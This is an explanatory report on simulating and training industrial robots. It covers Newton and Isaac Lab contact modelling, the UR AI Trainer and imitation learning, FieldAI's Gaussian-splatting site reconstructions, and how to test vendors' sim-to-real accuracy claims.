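Cables are even harder to simulate because they change shape with every push and can touch themselves. The engine has to track many points along the cable instead of one rigid body. PhysX can simulate soft objects, but a newer version of *Known Physics Limitations* says that soft objects do not support contact reports. An engineer could see a simulated hose bend against a housing but could not use those reports to tell how hard it was pressing.

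### What Newton 1.0 and Isaac Lab 3.0 add

Newton is an open-source physics engine started by Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Disney Research. Nvidia announced version 1.0 at GTC in March 2026, and Nvidia's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* explains how the engine handles several of these problems.

For tight fits, Newton can store a signed distance field, a grid of values that give the distance to the part's surface, positive outside it and negative inside. This lets the engine use the detailed design geometry, whereas many simulators replace parts with simpler solid shapes that can fill in the socket a connector should enter. Nvidia's sample code allows up to 128 grid cells along a side, or about 0.4 mm per cell for a connector 50 mm long. Newton estimates the surface's position within each cell, but an engineer working with a gap of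 0.05 mm should check that a finer grid gives the same result.

Newton can also spread a contact over an area, a method called hydroelastic contact. A part touched at a single point by a simulated finger can spin almost freely, whereas a real rubber pad presses on a patch of the surface and resists the twist. Skild AI, an American robotics company, uses both methods to train policies for assembling racks of graphics processors, which involves inserting connectors and placing boards.

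Newton handles cables, cloth and rubber parts with a separate solver, which took longer to reach Nvidia's other tools. A reply in the Isaac Sim 6.0.1 forum thread *Newton Engine Cable (Cosserat Rod) Example (cable_twist) Support* confirmed that cables worked in Newton by itself but not yet through Isaac Sim, where Newton was still experimental. There was also no automatic way to convert a PhysX scene. FANUC has not said which engine its Isaac Sim mode uses for cables, so a buyer would need to ask, then check that engine's limits in the version they would install.

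Isaac Lab 3.0 lets users switch between the PhysX and Newton physics engines without having to change the task or its scoring. *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026) lists it among the updates announced at GTC Berlin on 21 October, and *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that it can now also model cables and cloth. If a policy trained in PhysX fails in Newton, it has probably learned to exploit some quirk of PhysX. Success in both is encouraging, but both engines could be using the same wrong friction value.

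Docca also reports that Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton trained up to 2.5 times as fast as version 2.3 with PhysX on a test of dexterous handling with cameras. Both the framework version and the physics engine changed, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from Newton. The test also measured training speed, not how accurately the simulator models contact.

### Samsung's refrigerator hoses

Samsung plans to use Newton to generate synthetic data for training vision-language-action models. In Nvidia's example, a robot has to push the rigid connector of a refrigerator's flexible water hose into its housing. The hose pulls on the connector throughout the movement.

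Newton calculates the robot and the hose with different solvers, which exchange information at every time step:

1. The robot solver applies the forces that the hose exerted in the previous step, then moves the robot.
2. Newton copies the gripper's new position and speed to stand-in bodies in the hose simulation.
3. The hose solver bends the hose around those bodies and calculates how hard it pulls on them.
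4. Newton saves those forces for the robot's next step.

The hose's pull therefore reaches the robot one simulation step late. If the hose is stiff and the steps are long, the delayed force can overshoot and make the simulated gripper shake.

Lightwheel, which builds models for robot simulation, tunes the models for Newton using measurements of real objects. Nvidia's sample code shows why this is necessary. It gives a cable 6 mm thick a bending stiffness of 3 N·m², while a solid cord of the same thickness made of fairly stiff rubber would have a stiffness of about 0.0006 N·m². If the rubber cord were clamped at one end with 100 mm sticking out horizontally, its tip would sag about 6.5 mm under the cord's own weight. With the sample's stiffness, it would sag little more than a thousandth of a millimetre.

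Nvidia does not say that these numbers describe Samsung's hose, and anyone who copied them would simulate something closer to a metal rod. In that simulation, the connector would point wherever the gripper points. A real hose would pull the connector out of line, and a policy trained on the rod would not have learned to correct for it. The sag test is an easy way to catch this error. The engineer should repeat it on hoses from several batches, including some that have been tightly coiled and some that are cold, since coiling and cold can both change how a hose bends.

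Nvidia shows the insertion in simulation but reports no results from Samsung's production lines. The demonstration is a good example of how to set up a cable simulation, but it does not yet show that the trained models work in a factory.

### Does matching motion remove the sim-to-real gap?

In its May announcement, FANUC wrote that robots in Isaac Sim keep "identical trajectories and cycle times to real machines", thereby "removing the sim-to-real gap". This is a reasonable claim about the commanded motion of a robot that follows a fixed path and touches nothing, although the real arm still needs calibration to reach the right place. The claim is much less convincing for cables and insertion, which FANUC discusses in the sentence directly before it.

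In bin picking, a real arm can move exactly as simulated and still deliver a different number of parts. Suppose each attempt takes 6 seconds, whether or not it succeeds. If 98% of attempts succeed in simulation, the simulated robot delivers about 588 castings an hour. If only 80% succeed on the real line because the castings are oily, the real robot delivers 480, even though each movement takes as long as ROBOGUIDE predicted.

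For insertion, even the trajectory may differ between the simulation and the real robot. A robot that searches for a hole by feel changes its path according to the forces it measures. If the simulated forces are wrong, FANUC's control algorithms will produce a different path from the real robot's, even when the algorithms work correctly.

FANUC's exhibits in 2026 fit this distinction. FANUC America announced an Isaac Sim digital twin of a palletising robot for the Automate show in June. American Machinist's *Physical AI and the Future of Manufacturing* previewed a live twin of a spot-welding robot for the IMTS manufacturing show. Both jobs depend mostly on the robot's own motion. The preview also included two real arms that used cameras and force data to insert connectors.

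FANUC's May announcement does not compare simulated picks or insertions with real ones. A buyer with loose or flexible parts should ask for a comparison that counts slips, jams and tangled parts separately, because the overall success rates can match even when the simulation produces too many failures of one kind and too few of another.

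## Recording demonstrations with Universal Robots' AI Trainer

The UR AI Trainer lets engineers record demonstrations on real robots for imitation learning when they cannot simulate a contact well. Because the robot handles real objects, nobody has to estimate the friction of cardboard or the stiffness of a hose. However, each demonstration takes a person at least as long as the task itself.

### The recording station

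The station at GTC had four arms, and one person needs all four to record a two-handed task. Visitors guided two small UR3e arms, the leaders, while two larger UR7e arms, the followers, copied their movements and packed a smartphone into its box, according to Control Design's *Universal Robots and Scale AI unveil UR AI Trainer at GTC*.

The leaders also provide force feedback, so when a follower presses on the lid of the box, the person holding the leader feels resistance. Without that feedback, operators have to judge the pressure by eye and may crush the cardboard before noticing. Universal Robots uses Direct Torque Control for this, which lets software set the turning force at each joint instead of only the joint's position.

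Scale AI's software records joint positions, forces, torques and video from several cameras. Staff can use the software to replay, check and delete recordings. Universal Robots says it also tracks who made each recording and how long it took.

For each moment, the recording pairs what the sensors measured with what the follower did next. Training adjusts the policy until its predicted actions come close to the recorded ones. The policy can then respond to new measurements, for instance when the box has moved. The AI Trainer can also replay a recording, but the arms then repeat the recorded motion and miss a box that has moved a few centimetres. A buyer watching a demonstration can move the box to see whether the arms are following a trained policy or replaying a recording.

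### The same task in Isaac Sim

In the Isaac Sim version, visitors controlled two virtual UR3e arms with a pair of Haply Inverse3 devices, desktop controllers that push back on the user's hand. A person still demonstrates the task, but the physics engine calculates the forces.

| | Real arms | Isaac Sim with haptic devices |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Four arms, grippers, a frame, cameras and a supply of boxes | Two haptic devices, a computer with a suitable graphics card, and the work of building the scene |
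| Force realism | Sensors measure real contact | Wrong friction or stiffness values produce wrong forces |
| Speed | Real time, plus a manual reset after each take | Real time, but the scene resets at once and software can make altered copies |
| Variety | Real parts differ without any extra work, but staff must arrange each new scene | New lighting and positions cost little, but the scene has only the variation that the engineer included |

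The main appeal of recording demonstrations virtually is that software can make altered copies of them, and Universal Robots is considering using Nvidia's Physical AI Data Factory Blueprint to produce these copies in bulk. A recorded motion stays valid when the software changes the colour of the light, but if the software moves the box, it also has to adjust the motion and check that the phone still ends up inside.

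Robots can sometimes be trained in simulation without human demonstrations. Nvidia describes policies for Universal Robots arms that trained entirely in simulation and assembled several gears from random starting positions, with no further training on real robots. Gears suit this approach because they are rigid and have exact design models. Phone packaging is a better candidate for real recordings because it includes thin paper and card that bend.

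### What Generalist AI's model did

At the same booth, two UR7e arms packed phones with no one guiding them. According to The Next Web's *Universal Robots and Scale AI launch the UR AI Trainer* (2026), they ran GEN-0, a model from Generalist AI, a company founded by former Google DeepMind researchers and backed by Nvidia's venture arm.

Generalist AI's *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo* says the arms were running the task two days after they reached the company's Boston office. The team then shipped the robot to San Francisco and spent three full working days on final preparation. The team collected no training data in the exhibition hall, and the robot ran throughout the conference's opening hours. Generalist published no success rate for the show.

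The closest figures come from April 2026, when Generalist AI introduced its next model, GEN-1. On a similar phone-packing task, GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 62% for GEN-0 and 42% for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. The 62% figure is for the November 2025 version of GEN-0. Generalist improved the model before GTC, so the version shown there may have done better.

GEN-1 also packed a phone in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. At that pace a robot would pack about 232 phones an hour, and with a 99% success rate it would fail two or three times an hour. That could be acceptable if a worker nearby can clear the failures, but probably not on an unattended night shift.

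Universal Robots arms may not have achieved the 99%. Elite Robots (2026), a rival maker of collaborative arms, says Generalist used Elite's arms to collect data and validate GEN-1.

The demonstration is also weak evidence for the AI Trainer. GEN-1's pretraining used more than half a million hours of recordings, mostly or entirely of people wearing low-cost devices, and none from robots. Generalist then added about one hour of robot data for each task. Generalist also says ordinary remote control of robots produces slow, hesitant recordings because operators feel no forces, see poorly and have to cope with delays. The AI Trainer's force feedback directly addresses only the inability to feel forces.

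Anders Beck, a vice president at Universal Robots, argues in *Imitation learning is reshaping the training of physical AI for industrial environments* that teams should collect data on the same robots they will deploy, because forces and dynamics differ between robots. Generalist's results support this for the last hour of training, but they also suggest that most of the data doesn't have to come from industrial arms. A factory would therefore do better to use the AI Trainer to adapt an existing model than to build one from scratch.

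Accounts conflict on how much data the adaptation takes. Machine Design's *The AI Trainer, the Generalist and the Cable Inserter* (2026) reports that a later Generalist demonstration, an assembly task on two UR12e arms at the Automate show, used "hundreds of hours" of operator-guided input. That is far more than Generalist's one hour per task. The tasks differ, and the larger figure may include data not specific to the task.

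### How imitation learning fails

Skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to correct them. If the robot sets the lid down 5 mm too far to the left and no recording shows a lid in that position, its next movement is partly a guess and may push the lid further off. Small errors accumulate until the robot is in a situation that no demonstration covered.

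Mistakes do the most harm in long tasks. If the robot cannot recover, doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the expected time off course, because the robot has twice as many chances to go wrong and about twice as long to stay wrong after each mistake.

*FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) tested two policies on a two-armed robot in a breakfast-preparation task lasting several minutes. Each policy completed a little over half of the stages on average, but neither finished the whole task in 25 attempts because a single misstep could stall a run.

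The team then had a person name each step and move on only when the robot had completed it. The policy trained on recordings with a written label for every step now succeeded in 76% of attempts, compared with 16% for the policy trained with a single instruction for the whole task. Much of the difficulty was evidently in keeping track of the sequence, and more recordings without step labels might not fix that.

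To address drift, the operator can instead begin some takes with the lid crooked or the phone half out of its tray, then correct the problem. Once a policy is running, a person can take over when it drifts and add the correction to the training data. Some models also recover in ways nobody taught them. Generalist reports that GEN-1 can put down a badly held washer and pick it up again, but warns that such improvisation can be a liability. For example, it may be fine to shake a bag to settle its contents but not to shake a boxed phone.

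Differences between demonstrators can cause another kind of failure. If one operator reaches around the left side of the box and another around the right, a simple policy may average the two and drive the gripper into the middle. Newer policies can choose one route but may switch a moment later, which makes the arm hesitate. Pauses can also cause problems, because an operator who stops to think before every insertion records many images in which the demonstrated action is to stay still, and the robot may later freeze at the same point.

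The operators should therefore agree on a method, including which hand holds the box and which flap closes first, but vary the scene as much as possible. The people who recorded the FineART data rearranged the objects for every take and switched to a new set every five takes. If a policy hesitates, the engineer can use Scale's record of who made each take to look for operators whose methods differ.

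### FANUC's T-shirt folding

FANUC used imitation learning for a task with even more variation. For its May 2026 exhibition, it trained two of its CRX collaborative arms to fold T-shirts with GR00T N, a version of Nvidia's open robot model. An operator folded shirts using the arms, and the model learned from those examples. Stored waypoints are of little use for folding because a shirt lies differently each time and changes shape when pulled.

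FANUC acknowledges that robots trained by imitation have tended to move in separate, jerky segments. It does not explain why, but a common cause is that many policies produce a short batch of movements, check the cameras, then produce another. If the new batch starts at a slightly different position or speed, the arm jolts. FANUC says it combined GR00T N with its own motion control to make the movement smooth and continuous.

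Smoothing is a useful contribution from a robot maker, since jolts can shake a part loose and wear out joints. But it does not improve the policy's decisions, so a robot can still move smoothly to the wrong corner of a shirt. Smoothing can also round off or delay a quick correction, which hardly matters with cloth but could jam a pin in a tight hole.

FANUC published no success rate, folding time or number of demonstrations. Elsewhere, the best policy that Choghari and colleagues tested folded a towel in 11 of 25 attempts, while Generalist reports that GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row. A video of one good fold wouldn't distinguish between these levels of reliability.

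### A budget for 200 demonstrations

A factory that records 200 usable demonstrations of 90 seconds each gets 5 hours of data, but recording and labelling them takes much longer. If resetting the box and phone takes a minute, each take occupies the station for 150 seconds. If the team rejects one take in four, it has to record about 267, which takes just over 11 hours. Labelling the steps at three minutes per accepted take adds another 10 hours, for a total of about 21 hours before training starts.

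Variety uses up the 200 quickly. Five phone models under four kinds of lighting make 20 combinations, with only ten demonstrations of each.

Whether 200 demonstrations are enough depends heavily on the starting model. Choghari and colleagues adapted several models to a new two-armed robot, using five tasks that included folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. The model first trained on FineART succeeded in 26% of attempts after 25 demonstrations per task and 34% after 250. Without the FineART training, the same model reached only 18% after 250, less than the FineART-trained model achieved with a tenth as many demonstrations.

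Generalist's one hour of data would be 40 takes of 90 seconds. Its later model, GEN-1.5, needed even less data for simpler tasks such as stacking two cups. IoT Tech News reports an average success rate of 59% after one demonstration and 83% after about 50, which took five minutes to record. These tests used different tasks and robots, so a factory cannot use them to work out how many takes it needs. It would be sensible to record 50, train and test a policy, and look at the failures before recording the other 150.

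### Availability and the promised dataset

The AI Trainer is on sale, at least in the United States. Universal Robots supplies the four arms, its AI Accelerator computer and the recording software. Customers buy the frame and other hardware through Vention, a Canadian automation company, and the grippers from Robotiq. The system requires PolyScope X, the newer version of Universal Robots' control software.

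Universal Robots publishes no price for the AI Trainer and asks buyers to fill in a form. Its *Introducing the new UR AI Trainer* lists the intended users as research teams, industrial development groups, AI companies and system integrators, so an ordinary factory may be better off hiring an integrator that already has a station.

In June 2026 Robotics & Automation News quoted Jean-Pierre Hathout, president of Universal Robots' parent group, Teradyne Robotics, as saying that manufacturers could buy the physical AI applications at its Automate booth "today". Neither company appears to have named a customer that uses the AI Trainer in production. Universal Robots often cites its 100,000 installed robots as a foundation for collecting data, but most would need cameras and new software to record anything useful, and an arm that replays stored waypoints repeats the same motion thousands of times.

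In March, Universal Robots also promised that it and Scale AI would release a large industrial dataset from its robots "later this year". They do not appear to have done so by early December. On 29 October, Scale and the AI company Hugging Face released FineART, which Choghari, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) called Scale's first open-source robotics dataset. Its 40,543 recordings, totalling 1,718 hours, come from research arms made by Trossen, not Universal Robots.

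A factory could still start from FineART, because the data, the model and the training code are all open. But most of the data covers picking, placing and sorting, and only about 44 hours show precise insertion. Anyone who wants a robot to pack phones or fit connectors will have to record demonstrations of that task themselves.

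## FieldAI's data flywheel on industrial sites

The AI Trainer produces data only while a person operates it. FieldAI wants robots to produce training data as a by-product of ordinary work, such as walking round a building site every evening to photograph progress. It calls this a data flywheel because data from each new site should improve the software used at all the others.

FieldAI does not make robots. It licenses its software to robot makers, according to Construction Digital's *McLaren Deploys Autonomous Robots via FieldAI Partnership*, and the software can run on robot dogs, humanoids, drones and wheeled rovers.

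Like a factory cell, a building site has design drawings, but they show the finished building without the scaffolding, pallets and half-built walls that a robot encounters on a given day. Even the finished parts can differ from the plan. On one project, FieldAI's software compared scans of more than 50,000 installed items with the design model and found 14 critical clashes in a month, according to the industry group Building Transformations.

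FieldAI's robots can navigate a site without a 3D model of it. The Construction Index reports that their software does not depend on earlier maps, planned routes or equipment installed on site. FieldAI uses 3D models to train and test the software, and customers can use them to plan work. A mistake in a model is therefore less likely to cause an immediate accident than to make a later version of the software learn something false or pass a test it should fail.

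### From a site recording to an updated robot

A robot dog that inspects an unfinished office block every evening, for example, records camera images, depth readings and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, as it walks. FieldAI (2026) says that collecting this data needs no separate scanning trip.

NuRec then reconstructs the floor in 3D from the recordings, and engineers can load the result into Isaac Sim. In the simulation, FieldAI's software receives simulated sensor readings and steers a simulated robot, so a team can send the robot down the same corridor hundreds of times without risking workers or a real robot.

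FieldAI trains policies both in Isaac Lab and on real recordings. An earlier FieldAI article describes giving the robot a different goal in each of Isaac Lab's parallel copies of an environment.

One aim is to make the robots less hesitant. When FieldAI's software detects something unfamiliar, it slows the robot down or picks a more cautious route. That is sensible near an open lift shaft but wasteful for a reflection in a puddle. Training in reconstructions that contain puddles should help the software distinguish reflections from real hazards.

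Finally, the improved policy goes back to the robots, which record more data. FieldAI explains this step least, and does not say how often it updates the fleet or what tests a new version has to pass. An update that fixes a problem on one site could cause another elsewhere, so it would be safer to try each version on a few robots first and keep the old one ready.

Only part of the loop was in place in March 2026. FieldAI already used Isaac Lab, Isaac Sim and OSMO, an Nvidia program that runs the processing jobs. It was still integrating NuRec and planned to generate families of simulated sites from real ones.

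### How Gaussian splatting rebuilds a scene

NuRec uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge number of soft blobs called splats. Each splat has a position, size, shape, colour and opacity. The colour can change with the viewing angle, which helps reproduce shiny surfaces.

The software starts with photographs and an estimate of where the camera was for each one. It places splats roughly where the surfaces seem to be, renders the view from one camera position and compares the result with the photograph. Then it adjusts the splats to reduce the difference. It repeats this many thousands of times, adding splats where detail is missing, until the renderings closely resemble the photographs. The software can also render views from positions between the original ones.

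To colour a pixel, the renderer works through the splats along that line of sight, from front to back. Each splat contributes its own colour in proportion to its opacity and to the light that the splats in front let through:

C = Σ cᵢ × αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of splat i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. If three grey splats each have an opacity of 0.6, the first contributes 60% of the pixel's colour, the second 24% and the third 9.6%. Together they contribute 93.6%, so the camera image shows an almost solid grey wall.

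### Why a realistic wall may not be solid

Suppose those three splats are 2.00, 2.05 and 2.10 m from the camera. The picture looks right, but the wall has no single position. The basic method compares only colours, and splats on a plain wall can move several centimetres forwards or backwards with almost no effect on the picture. Polished floors are worse, because the software may reproduce a reflection by placing splats below the floor. Lidar and depth readings help locate surfaces, though glass and mirrors can distort those readings too.

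A physics engine also needs data on where objects collide. Splats are instructions for drawing a picture and have no hard boundary, weight or friction, so if engineers loaded only the splats into a simulator, the robot dog would fall through the floor.

The usual fix is to build a second, invisible copy of the scene out of solid surfaces, often using the lidar data, and align it with the splats. The simulated camera then records the splats as the robot walks on the solid copy. FieldAI does not explain how it makes this copy or how accurate the copy is.

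Small errors in the solid copy can seriously affect what a robot learns. A scaffolding tube is about 48 mm thick, so a copy built from 100 mm blocks may leave it out. Heavy smoothing can turn a staircase with 170 mm risers and 280 mm treads into a ramp of about 31 degrees. A robot could learn to climb that ramp well and then trip on the first real step, even though its camera images showed normal stairs throughout training.

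How much each copy matters depends on which sensors the policy uses. According to Niantic Spatial's account of robot training, early learned walking policies relied on joint readings and contact forces, and later ones added height scans and lidar. Those policies mostly need accurate shapes. Policies that steer by camera also need accurate images, and splatting helps them most.

A basic reconstruction is also static. FieldAI describes everything in it as "baked together", so a robot cannot turn a valve or open a door. The company wants to label individual objects in Omniverse so that software can treat them separately, which would help robots learn to handle tools and equipment. But lifting a toolbox out of the scene exposes a patch of floor that no camera captured, and that gap has to be filled in. The toolbox would also need a weight and working joints.

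### Moving objects, old scans and unseen areas

Splatting works best when nothing moves during the recording. If a worker walks past, some photographs show the worker and others show the wall behind, and the software may render a translucent smear. A simulated robot that stops or swerves in an apparently empty corridor is a sign of this problem. Engineers can remove people and vehicles from the images before reconstruction, but they then need to add moving ones to the simulation separately so the robot can practice giving way.

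Scans also become outdated as a site changes. If builders put up a partition on Tuesday, a robot tested in Monday's reconstruction will plan a route through it. Failures that cluster where construction is busiest, or new lidar readings that don't match the model, suggest that the scan is out of date. On the busiest sites, even a reconstruction that takes twelve hours could be out of date by the time it is finished.

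That delay matters for a customer who wants to know where the pallets are now, but much less for general training, because Monday's scan still shows a realistic corridor. FieldAI could reasonably keep old scans for years as practice sites but not use them to approve a specific route.

Unseen areas are harder to notice. The robot dog records only what is visible from its own path and height, and the software may leave holes elsewhere or fill them with stray splats. The scene then looks excellent along the recorded route but has serious flaws when the simulated camera moves a metre to one side. Engineers can check for this by holding back some photographs, preferably ones taken away from the main route, and comparing them with renderings from the same positions. FieldAI can deliver the view "from any angle" it promises only where the robots have recorded enough.

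Since the same software runs on different robots, a humanoid might train in a scene that a robot dog recorded. But the humanoid would look down on tabletops and pipes that the dog saw only from below. The loop may also collect the least data where robots most need practice, because a cautious robot avoids cluttered corners and slippery ramps. Operators may have to steer a robot through those places by hand.

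### What the Data Factory Blueprint adds

Even an accurate reconstruction shows the site only as it was during the recording. If the robot dog walked the corridor at noon, the splats' colours include the noon shadows, and engineers cannot simply remove the sunlight as they could in ABB's HyperReality.

The Physical AI Data Factory Blueprint, the reference design that Universal Robots was also considering, is meant to produce more varied data. Nvidia says it alters data, evaluates the results and coordinates the work. Nvidia's Cosmos models can turn one recorded walk into versions with evening light, a wet floor or dust in the air. The evaluation stage should discard bad versions, such as one in which a ladder is missing from the picture but still labeled. OSMO coordinates the jobs so that engineers do not have to start each one and move its files by hand.

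In March, FieldAI was adopting the blueprint through Microsoft's Azure cloud tools. It had not published any results from it.

Cosmos can generate a plausible image of dust without calculating how the dust would scatter a lidar's laser pulses. If engineers pair that image with lidar readings from a clear day, the robot may learn to rely on its lidar in conditions where the real sensor would struggle. Engineers would therefore still need some recordings from real dusty sites.

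Nvidia cites a Gartner forecast that synthetic data will make up more than 90% of training data for rare situations by 2030, up from 20% now. The forecast covers only how much synthetic data will be used, so FieldAI cannot use it to determine what mixture of real and generated data works best.

### Was it really 200 times faster?

FieldAI's chief executive, Ali Agha, gave the company's best-known figure in the March announcement. He said a senior executive at a global industrial manufacturer had told him that work that once took three and a half months now took twelve hours, "over 200 times faster than manual methods". Agha did not name the executive or the manufacturer, or say what the task was, but the rest of the announcement suggests that it was making a digital twin of a site.

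The arithmetic is correct for calendar time. Three and a half months is about 106 days, or 2,550 hours, and dividing by 12 gives roughly 213. But at 40 hours a week, the same period contains about 600 working hours, which makes the new method about 50 times faster.

Neither number measures the labour saved. Two surveyors may have worked full time for the three months, or one may have worked for three weeks and then waited for a contractor. The twelve hours might be almost all computer time, or might leave out the robot's recording and the staff who check the result. Calendar time is the better measure for someone who needs a current model, since a twin that takes three months will be badly out of date on a busy site. Someone who wants to cut costs needs to know how many paid hours each method takes.

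A fast reconstruction can also be less accurate. A fair comparison would use the same building, required accuracy and finished product, and would measure time from the first recording.

Other claims about FieldAI's software are more modest. Boston Dynamics' *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* reports that inspection and documentation time fell by more than 90%, making the work at least ten times faster. Building Transformations reports that the comparison of 50,000 installed items saved over 500 hours of manual work on one project. These figures cover different tasks, so they do not disprove the larger one, but they are probably a better starting point for a budget.

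### What would show that the robots improve

Faster reconstruction is useful, but it does not show that the robots improve. The most direct evidence would be fewer failures or human interventions per hour of operation as the training data grows. FieldAI would have to measure this at sites excluded from training, because a robot that has practised in a copy of a building may have learned only that building.

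The old and new versions should run on the same sites in the same weeks, since a site usually gets easier to cross as workers clear rubble and scaffolding. The routes also have to stay the same, because staff may otherwise stop sending the robot to difficult places. To find out what the reconstructions contribute, FieldAI could train two otherwise identical versions, one with the reconstructed sites and one without.

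Such a test takes a lot of robot time. Suppose the old version needs help once every 10 hours and the new one once every 20. After 100 hours each, the old version would be expected to have needed help 10 times and the new one 5 times. Two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large by chance about 30% of the time. After 400 hours each, the expected counts would be 40 and 20, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

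Intervention data alone can mislead, because a robot that stands still rarely needs help. FieldAI should also report how much of each planned route the robot completed and how often it slowed down as a precaution. The company says training in reconstructed sites helps it quantify that caution, so it may already have some of these numbers.

FieldAI does not appear to have published a test of this kind by early December 2026. It mostly publishes measures of activity. On a project with the American builder DPR, for example, it counted more than 45,000 photographs and more than 100 miles walked. If it had also counted the times someone had to help the robot, those 100 miles would have given a useful first estimate of reliability. The company also claims to have used lessons from Tokyo in San Diego. The loop should produce this kind of transfer, and comparing the San Diego robots with and without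 the Tokyo data would test whether it did.

For comparison, Nvidia trained a navigation system called COMPASS entirely in Isaac Lab simulation, without scanned sites or data from real robots, and reports about 80% success in real environments. A failure rate of about one trip in five is too high for unattended inspections, so real-site data could help a lot. FieldAI has not yet shown how much its site data improves navigation.

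### Customers and investors in late 2026

The main news in November was the rollout of robots at Kajima, a large Japanese construction company. FieldAI's *Field-Deployed General Robot Intelligence* lists a press release of 5 November on Kajima's "full-scale deployment" of robots with general-purpose autonomy software. Hải Ninh (2026), in *Kajima rolls out autonomous mobile robots powered by physical AI*, confirmed on 29 November that the rollout across Kajima's construction sites had begun. A customer that moves from trials to general use presumably finds the robots useful, so the rollout is better evidence of their usefulness than any conference demonstration, but it doesn't show that they improve from month to month.

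On 9 November, Nvidia also named FieldAI among the partners helping to bring its latest robotics research to other developers, Docca reported. Two months earlier, FieldAI had announced a partnership with the machinery maker Caterpillar. *Caterpillar partners with FieldAI for equipment automation* (Thibault, 2026) describes plans for autonomous functions in Caterpillar's machines, while *THEY TOOK R JOBS* (Borrás, 2026) focuses on robot dogs for safety inspections.

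Nvidia has a financial interest in FieldAI's success, so its praise for the company is not independent. Nvidia's venture capital arm, NVentures, is one of the investors from whom FieldAI had raised more than $400 million by March. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Robot software startup FieldAI is set to raise $700M* that FieldAI had signed preliminary terms to raise $700 million at a valuation of $10 billion, five times its value just over a year before. The deal had not closed then, and FieldAI does not appear to have announced its completion since. Stanciuc also put the company's combined revenue and customer contracts at more than $135 million, across over 30 customers. Because that total includes contracts, it does not measure annual sales.

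A company thinking of joining those customers should have a contract that says whether FieldAI may train on its recordings, who else can see them, and what happens to the trained models if the company leaves. A scan of a data centre or an energy plant can reveal security equipment, and images of a building site show the people who work there. FieldAI and the British builder McLaren Construction plan to work together on data security and regulation as they add robots, according to The Construction Index. Customers could also ask FieldAI to keep a few of their sites out of training and report the intervention rates there every month.

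## Testing whether simulated results hold on real robots

Virtual cells, simulated contact and reconstructed building sites are useful only if real robots behave as the simulations predict. ABB and Nvidia give a figure of 99% for this correspondence in RobotStudio HyperReality, but they use the figure to describe several different things.

### What the 99 percent figure could measure

ABB Robotics claimed to bridge the sim-to-real gap "with up to 99 percent accuracy". In its March announcement, it also wrote that Foxconn's assembly robots train virtually before moving to the production line "with 99 percent accuracy". In its companion post, Nvidia instead credited ABB's virtual controller with "99% correlation" between simulation and real behaviour. In another Nvidia article, ABB's Craig McDonnell spoke of "99% accuracy on the simulated version".

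Each wording suggests a different test. ABB describes the gap in terms of lighting, materials and environments, so bridging it with 99% accuracy could mean a vision model works almost as well on real images as on synthetic ones. For example, a model that finds 98% of brackets in simulation and 97% in the factory has kept 99% of its performance. A 99% correlation would mean that simulated and real measurements rise and fall together, though one set could still always be too high. The Foxconn figure sounds like a success rate, perhaps the share of parts the robots place correctly, but it could also be the share the camera locates.

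These numbers can't be substituted for one another, because an arm could match its simulated cycle time and still drop one part in five, as with the oily castings. "Up to 99%" also means that only the best case has to reach 99%.

ABB's longer article attributes the accuracy figure of about 99% to the virtual controller's use of the real firmware, which governs how the arm moves. The figure predates the HyperReality announcement. ABB's *Accelerate your business with cutting-edge robotics software*, a general product page that was online by November 2025, already advertised 99% accuracy "between virtual robot and real-world deployment". The figure therefore probably describes the robot's motion, in which case it is not evidence that a camera trained on synthetic images will find a bracket in evening light.

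ABB and Nvidia do not describe a test method in any of these places, or name the robot, the quantity they measured or the number of trials. The only footnote in the March announcement, "ABB Robotics analysis", covers the savings in cost and time. ABB (2026) offers its joint white paper with Nvidia to readers who fill in a form. A buyer could look for a method there, and should also ask ABB for the test report.

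Carmakers set a much clearer target in the 1990s. Simulated motion then often deviated strongly from real motion, according to Fraunhofer IPK's *Realistic Robot Simulation (RRS)*. The targets for the first version of the shared interface, released in 1994, were joint errors below 0.001 radians and motion-time errors below 3%, according to Dassault Systèmes' *RRS (Realistic Robot Simulation) In a Nutshell*. An error of 0.001 radians at one joint moves a tool 1 m away by 1 mm, so anyone with recordings from the real and simulated robots could check whether a simulator met the target. By 2000, the president of one simulation company was citing 98% accuracy for cycle times and motion planning in an interview for Manji's *Advances in Robotic Simulation Deliver More Bang for the Buck*, so a figure of 99% for motion alone would be believable but hardly new.

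### Measuring motion, vision and task success

A tester needs separate measures for the arm, the camera and the finished job. The table shows what a 99% result would mean for each.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What 99% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory error | Distance between the simulated and real tool positions at matching points on the path | Unclear without a reference length; 1% of a 1 m movement is 10 mm |
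| Cycle-time error | Difference between simulated and real time, divided by real time | A 6-second cycle is off by 0.06 seconds |
| Vision accuracy | Share of parts that the model finds in real photographs, with false detections and position errors counted separately | The camera misses one part in 100 |
| Task success rate | Attempts that the robot completes without help, divided by all attempts | At 600 attempts an hour, six fail |
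| Correlation | How closely simulated and real results follow a straight line, from −1 to 1 | The results rise and fall together, but their levels may differ |

RobotStudio's signal analyzer is suitable for measuring trajectory error. According to ABB, it records tool position, joint values and speed from either a virtual or a physical controller, so the engineer can run one program on both and compare the recordings. The largest error near the tray matters more than the average, because an arm may follow its path well in open air but drift where it has to fit between two walls.

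These recordings will not show poor absolute accuracy, because a controller usually calculates the tool's position from the joint angles. Detecting this error requires an external instrument, such as a laser tracker.

Cycle time is easier to measure, but simulated and real times can still differ. On ABB's user forum, Yu compared a real ABB 360 robot with the same system in RobotStudio and found the simulation 15% faster. Someone replied that the difference should be only a few percent and asked for the program. This is a single forum post, and the gap may reflect a wrong setting, but a gap that size would cut a line planned for 100 picks a minute to about 85.

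Published comparisons do not always measure how closely simulated results match real ones. In *Virtual Robot Controllers for Enhancing Reliability in Industrial Robot Commissioning*, Malik (2025) linked Universal Robots' URSim to a simulated cell for assembling battery modules and then built the real cell, but reported no measured errors between the two.

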